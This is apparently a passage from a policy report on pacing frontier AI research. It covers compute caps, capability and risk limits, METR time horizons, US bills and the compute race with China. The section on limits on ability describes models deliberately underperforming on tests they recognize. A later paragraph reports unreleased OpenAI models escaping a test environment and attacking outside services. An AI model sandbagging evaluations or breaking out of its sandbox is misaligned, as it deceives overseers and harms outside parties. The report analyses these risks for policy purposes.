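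This last rule leaves out models without enough informative scores, because a score near 0 or 100% is weak evidence of a model's ability. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model near that difficulty, one more ECI point raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points. A model at 166 already has an expected score of almost 99%, and another point adds only a quarter of a percentage point.

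In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Its score was 16 points above that of GPT-5, which came out about 13 months earlier. A regulator who wanted to halve this pace could test each company's best internal model every quarter and allow a gain of up to 2 points. If a company gained 4, the regulator would cut its research compute, by half if agents do all the research and by nearly 80% if people do, according to the labor^0.55 × compute^0.45 formula. The regulator could also start with a smaller cut and measure again three months later.

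AI Futures Project suggests adjusting its minimum compute shares in this way. It would add private benchmarks to the ECI to make the index harder to tune for, and have the government or outside testers evaluate internal models. Whoever runs the evaluations would have to use the same tests for everyone. Anthropic's internal version of the index uses mostly private benchmarks, and an online profile titled *Epoch AI* says that version's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

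A point on the index is also not a fixed amount of ability. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step depends on statistical assumptions. An overall score can hide differences in the skill that matters. Claude Fable 5.1 was 2 points behind Astra overall but 3 points ahead on software engineering, which is closer to AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the speed-up it found since 2024 may not extend to work whose results are hard to check.

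### Limits on ability or risk

With a limit on ability, nobody has to estimate algorithmic efficiency. If companies may not use a model above a certain level of ability, the rule applies whether they reached that level with more chips, better data, distillation or a new algorithm. Companies can also choose the cheapest way to stay within the limit.

Ability is still only an indirect measure of danger, because a capable model with good safeguards may be safer than a weaker one without them. AI Futures Project therefore describes a limit on risk itself, which outside assessors would enforce. In its example, companies "must incur less than 1% existential risk per month," meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. A company under this rule might choose algorithms ten times less efficient but safer. It could also advance faster when it had strong evidence of safety,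 which would give people more time to use capable AI for safety research.

A risk ceiling would have to be set carefully, because a constant risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year and 45% over five years. If five companies each ran a separate 1% risk, the total would be almost 5% a month, so the ceiling would have to cover the whole industry or shrink as companies joined. Assessors also have no record of similar catastrophes to calculate the risk from. Two careful teams could estimate it at 0.3% and 3% for the same company, and nobody could show which was wrong. AI Futures Project adds that auditors would need to recognize when a company was using AI to automate its research, so they would again have to classify work.

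### Why research ability is getting harder to measure

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. By early 2026, its tests were almost too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator with a 24-hour limit could not have told whether that model was under it. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

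METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

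This kind of judgment may determine when agents can do research without people, but experts have to grade it by hand and may disagree. Harder tests also cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that academics were shocked in 2024 when one set of science questions cost about $100,000.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This favors a target rate of growth over a fixed ceiling. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that equal multiples aren't equally hard, since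 going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Test results can also overstate how well models perform at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths inferred from ECI scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A ceiling based on tests alone could therefore restrict models that are still poor at real research.

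A limit on ability would give companies a reason to seek low scores, whereas they normally tune their models to score high on well-known benchmarks. A company could train a model to fail certain tasks, submit a weakened version, or give the testers poor tools. The model might also underperform on purpose if it recognized the test. Private benchmarks make tuning harder but do little to expose hidden ability, because a model can deliberately fail questions it has never seen.

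Even honest test results take time to produce. METR's evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks, and in mid-2026 it had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. According to Newsroom America, time horizons doubled every four months on METR's original plot. At that rate, they grow by almost 70% between quarterly tests.

### Input and outcome measures compared

| | Compute cap | Limit on ability | Risk ceiling |
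|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Applies before training starts | Mostly known after a model exists | Needs a forecast before each major step |
| Precision | Exact about chips, but less informative about ability each year | Closer to the goal, with wide errors for the best models | Closest to the goal, with no agreed calculation |
| Manipulation | Hidden chips and relabeled work | Deliberately low scores and weakened test versions | Pressure on assessors and selective evidence |

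A compute cap is better for day-to-day enforcement because a regulator can refuse extra chips before a project begins, while a test may not reveal a dangerous ability until the company is already using the model. Ability tests are more useful for deciding how far to move the cap.

A regulator could combine a cap with ability tests by making the cap fall by default, at 9% a month for example, and slowing the fall only when tests showed that progress was below the target. Companies would then have a reason to cooperate with testers, because late or unclear results would leave the cap falling at the full rate. They would also have a stronger reason to make their models look weak. The regulator could compare the scores with evidence that is harder for a company to fake without disrupting its own work, such as the figures on staff time and agents' compute that Chan and colleagues propose. If a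 model scored poorly on research tasks while the company's researchers handed it most of their work, the regulator would have good reason to distrust the score.

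## Who would set the limits, and what they would cost

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. It began with 1,134 signatures from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison gives a later count of 1,324. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company.

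The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress," as quoted by Fortune, and asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't ask for a slowdown, and the letter doesn't specify which inputs to limit or who would limit them. Fortune reports that one of their main concerns was the combination of two risks: AI systems that design and train their own successors, and AI systems with aims their developers didn't intend.

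That concern is about research inside companies, which existing laws barely restrict. Laws based on training compute mostly require developers to test and report on their models. Newer proposals go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for limits on how soon a company may use a new model for research, and wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases.

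### The Institute for Progress framework

IFP's August 2026 framework was an early attempt to turn the letter into policy. It divides the argument for pacing into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that the option to pace is a good response. IFP finds the most evidence for the first claim. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and a simple METR forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of research tasks by 2032. But IFP also thinks full automation might only keep progress on its present trend.

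Under the framework, limits would therefore apply only once a company crossed a threshold for a risky kind of automated research. Incentives would then push the company to move compute and staff into serving more customers, building new applications or making further automation safer.

For example, a threshold might be based on how often new models bring a jump in hacking ability as large as Claude Mythos did. If such jumps began to arrive every week, the company would shift chips from the research behind the jumps to serving customers or defending against hacking. IFP stresses that AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

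IFP leaves the hardest choices open, including which activities to cover and whether the government should influence where the resources go. Judging whether a threshold has been crossed could also be difficult. There have been disputes over whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, even though the company wrote the definition and holds all the data.

In the meantime, IFP recommends 23 measures that would be useful even if the risks turned out to be small. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would get at least $84 million a year. It would also lead a consortium with industry to develop verification tools and build a data center whose work outsiders could fully verify.

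### US bills and the inputs they touch

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft by early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Only one would let the government limit research inputs directly.

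| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it would control |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Models before internal or external use, growth in ability, and research inputs |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Release of advanced models, through a license |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Models, through evaluations and a power to block |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Systems with listed abilities or traits, and advanced development in general |
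| California package | Introduced on December 7 | Self-improving AI, through a temporary moratorium |

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft doesn't say which input to limit. CAISI could cap research compute, require a deployment lag or set a target for capability growth, so the law's effect on research would depend on what CAISI later decided.

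Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, though emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff also supported a legal requirement for independent monitors inside every AI company. The monitors would matter more for pacing than the approval requirement, which doesn't by itself stop a company from using an unreleased model for research.

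The original FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties and set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. Jay Obernolte, the original bill's Republican lead sponsor, hasn't formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, and also lets states go further, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

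The bans target the results of research more than its inputs. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). California's moratorium comes with bills on human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A ban on self-improving AI must distinguish self-improvement from ordinary engineering. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips.

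None of these proposals was law in early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that hasn't passed by then.

### Voluntary, national and international arrangements

Companies could voluntarily disclose and limit their inputs, a government could require them to, or rival governments could agree on limits. The three arrangements differ in what an outsider could realistically observe.

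| Input | Voluntary disclosure | National regulation | Agreement between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Company totals, which outsiders can compare with permits and satellite images | A chip register and surprise inspections | Sales records, satellite images and visits to declared sites |
| Large training runs | Whatever the company reports | Logs and auditors | Inspectors now, and power sensors once both sides trust them |
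| Experiments and research agents | Shares of compute, if the company allows a check | Logs, transcripts and interviews with staff | Very little, except on chips restricted to inference |
| Age of models used for research | The company's statement | Evaluators inside the company | Proofs or repeated samples on monitored chips |
| Training data | Very little | Contracts and records of sources | Almost nothing |

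Anthropic has gone furthest with voluntary limits. It has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). The company also delayed a large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay sets back dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, since research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

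Amodei argues that a company should act first because good practices spread. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account, and the argument works best for practices that require little sacrifice. A company that gives up most of its research compute while rivals keep theirs could lose the lead that makes its example attractive.

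Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a company preparing to sell shares to the public shouldn't set its own speed. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of METR to bank regulators, whose findings matter because the government can impose serious penalties. METR, for example, couldn't compel Anthropic to go through with the planned check of its compute. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations therefore asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits.

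A national regulator could demand the logs, but the penalty has to be large enough to make companies comply. An earlier bipartisan bill set it at $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about 13 minutes, so the power to halt research would be a stronger threat.

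National rules apply only within a country's borders, though. An agreement with China could cover developers in both countries but would have to rely on evidence that neither side could easily fake. The most realistic early agreements would therefore cover chips and large training runs, and leave most experiments unobserved. The two governments have so far set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. IFP suggests using the governments' existing talks on AI to develop guidelines and prepare verification.

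### The American lead over China

The most common objection to a US limit is that China would catch up. Parrack replies that the US has room to slow down because its main advantage is its roughly nine-to-one lead in compute, rather than the few months by which its best models are ahead. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Because research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, Parrack estimates that the American company would do research only about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5) when both have equally capable AI.

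The same rule shows how much of the advantage a cap would use up. Suppose both companies start out using 64% of their compute for research, and only the American company faces a cap.

| Situation | American research compute relative to Chinese | American research speed relative to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 19% cap | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 15% cap | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 15% cap, Chinese company's compute doubles | 0.41 | 0.64 |
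| 15% cap, Chinese company's compute triples | 0.27 | 0.52 |

A cut to 19%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would leave the two companies about equally fast. Parrack's argument therefore supports a cap about this tight, but a much tighter one would eliminate the advantage. Below 19%, the American company falls behind more sharply if agents do all the research and speed is proportional to compute.

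Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. The last row shows the effect if pooling tripled one developer's compute. The US could respond by pooling too or by loosening the cap.

Export controls might also fail, and smuggling and legal rentals abroad already weaken them. If Chinese companies' compute doubled, the uncapped American speed advantage would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3. This is why Amodei pairs pacing with tighter chip controls.

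Finally, the US might lose its lead by accident. One of Parrack's suggestions is to set American research spending at, say, twice China's, but this requires a good estimate of China's compute. Epoch AI's estimate for the Horinger campus alone has almost a fourfold range. If the US estimated Chinese research compute at half its true level, doubling that estimate would only match China.

The compute lead also affects how much AI each country can use in its economy and armed forces. If China put half its compute into research and American companies together matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China. That would give the US some protection even if the two countries' models were equally capable.

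AI Futures Project adds that slower AI progress in America would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. The strength of this reply depends on how much of China's progress comes from American models, which nobody has measured well. Parrack also argues that the American lead is worth little while China can steal it, and that pacing would give companies time to improve their security.

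These replies work better for a delay of months than for one of many years. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei is more optimistic about building AI safely and opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. Whether the US can slow down alone without losing its lead therefore depends partly on how long safety research takes.

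### Delayed benefits

Slower progress at the frontier would also delay medical discoveries, new technologies and economic growth. IFP takes this loss seriously, but points out that compute taken from research can immediately serve customers or run specialized scientific models. The size of the loss depends on whether people are waiting for better AI or for wider access to existing AI. A hospital that can't get enough capacity to run a current model would gain from the shift, while a patient whose disease only a much better model could help cure would lose. Where clinical trials or factories set the pace, delaying a model by a few months may delay its benefits by less than that.

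Parrack suggests that pacing might not slow progress at all, because rushing leads to setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. But nobody has shown that a cap on research compute would have prevented these setbacks, and a company moving more slowly might still make the same mistakes. It is safer to assume that pacing delays some benefits and to weigh that delay against the risk that pacing removes.

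### Trade secrets and concentrated power

NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the earlier bipartisan bill's audits and data sharing "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records," the Washington Examiner reports. The concern is reasonable, since an auditor who can read code and transcripts could pass a valuable training method to a competitor. But Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to its employees', and a company can make auditors sign the same agreements as its staff. The public also needs to see much less than the auditor. A report that 19% of compute went to research reveals no algorithms, though rivals could learn something about strategy from it.

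Regulators could also abuse the power to stop a training run, using it to favor a friendly company or punish a critic. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports a power to block dangerous models but warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power." Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments about risk, but still prefers the government's judgment to the companies'. Numerical limits leave officials less discretion than judgments about whether a model is safe, although someone must still grant exceptions.

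Companies' own preferences deserve the same suspicion. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim writes that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would arguably have made it harder to stop a dangerous release.

A limit can also entrench the largest companies. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million H100-equivalents could use up to 150,000 for research, while one with 100,000 could use up to 15,000. The larger company keeps its tenfold advantage and can spread the cost of audits over more revenue. Capping every company at the same number of H100-equivalents would close the gap but might leave small companies unrestricted. The original FRONTIER Act varied its duties by company size, which would help with the cost of audits but not with the difference in compute.

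Leaving research unrestricted could concentrate power too. IFP warns that a company whose models improve quickly in private could gain large advantages in business, hacking and persuasion over everyone who has only its public models. A cap on research slows the growth of the gap between private and public models, while a rule that delays only public release widens it.

### Limits before the danger is clear

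Some people object to restricting research before anyone has shown that automating it is dangerous. IFP describes the evidence on the risks as limited, and its proposal to wait for a threshold is partly a response to this objection. Recent incidents show that models can cause harm before release, though not that faster research would lead to a catastrophe. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, and the company has since notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents, according to Parrack.

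Waiting for proof is risky because regulators would still need time to write definitions, hire auditors and test sensors. Leicht notes that Congress may take longer to pass a bill than a company takes to produce a new generation of models. Even quarterly reports could miss important changes in 2027. Disclosure and a chip inventory restrict almost no research, so the case for waiting is much weaker against them than against an immediate cap.

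Leicht divides pacing into input limits, safety gates that a company must pass before it continues, and speed limits on progress itself, and recommends combining them in sequence. Leicht's larger worry is political. Politicians like input limits because they are easy to measure and agree to, but Leicht thinks companies could easily game them. Some companies would also give up less than others. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to inference, and cynics note that Meta is better at distributing products than at making research breakthroughs.

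The coalition is also hard to hold together. Someone can want strict safety standards but not slower progress, or support slower progress as a way to avoid strict standards. Leicht thinks pacing could appeal to technology enthusiasts too, since very rapid progress might frighten the government into taking control of the industry. But while the policy remains vague, opponents can attack versions nobody supports, and advocates can promise benefits no actual version would bring.

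Leicht expects politicians to want a limit soon, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a workable one, politicians may shut down a company or two, ban new models, or require all compute to be used for serving customers. IFP fears a similar reaction and cites a proposed ban on AI data centers, which would slow research but also take compute away from customers and safety researchers.
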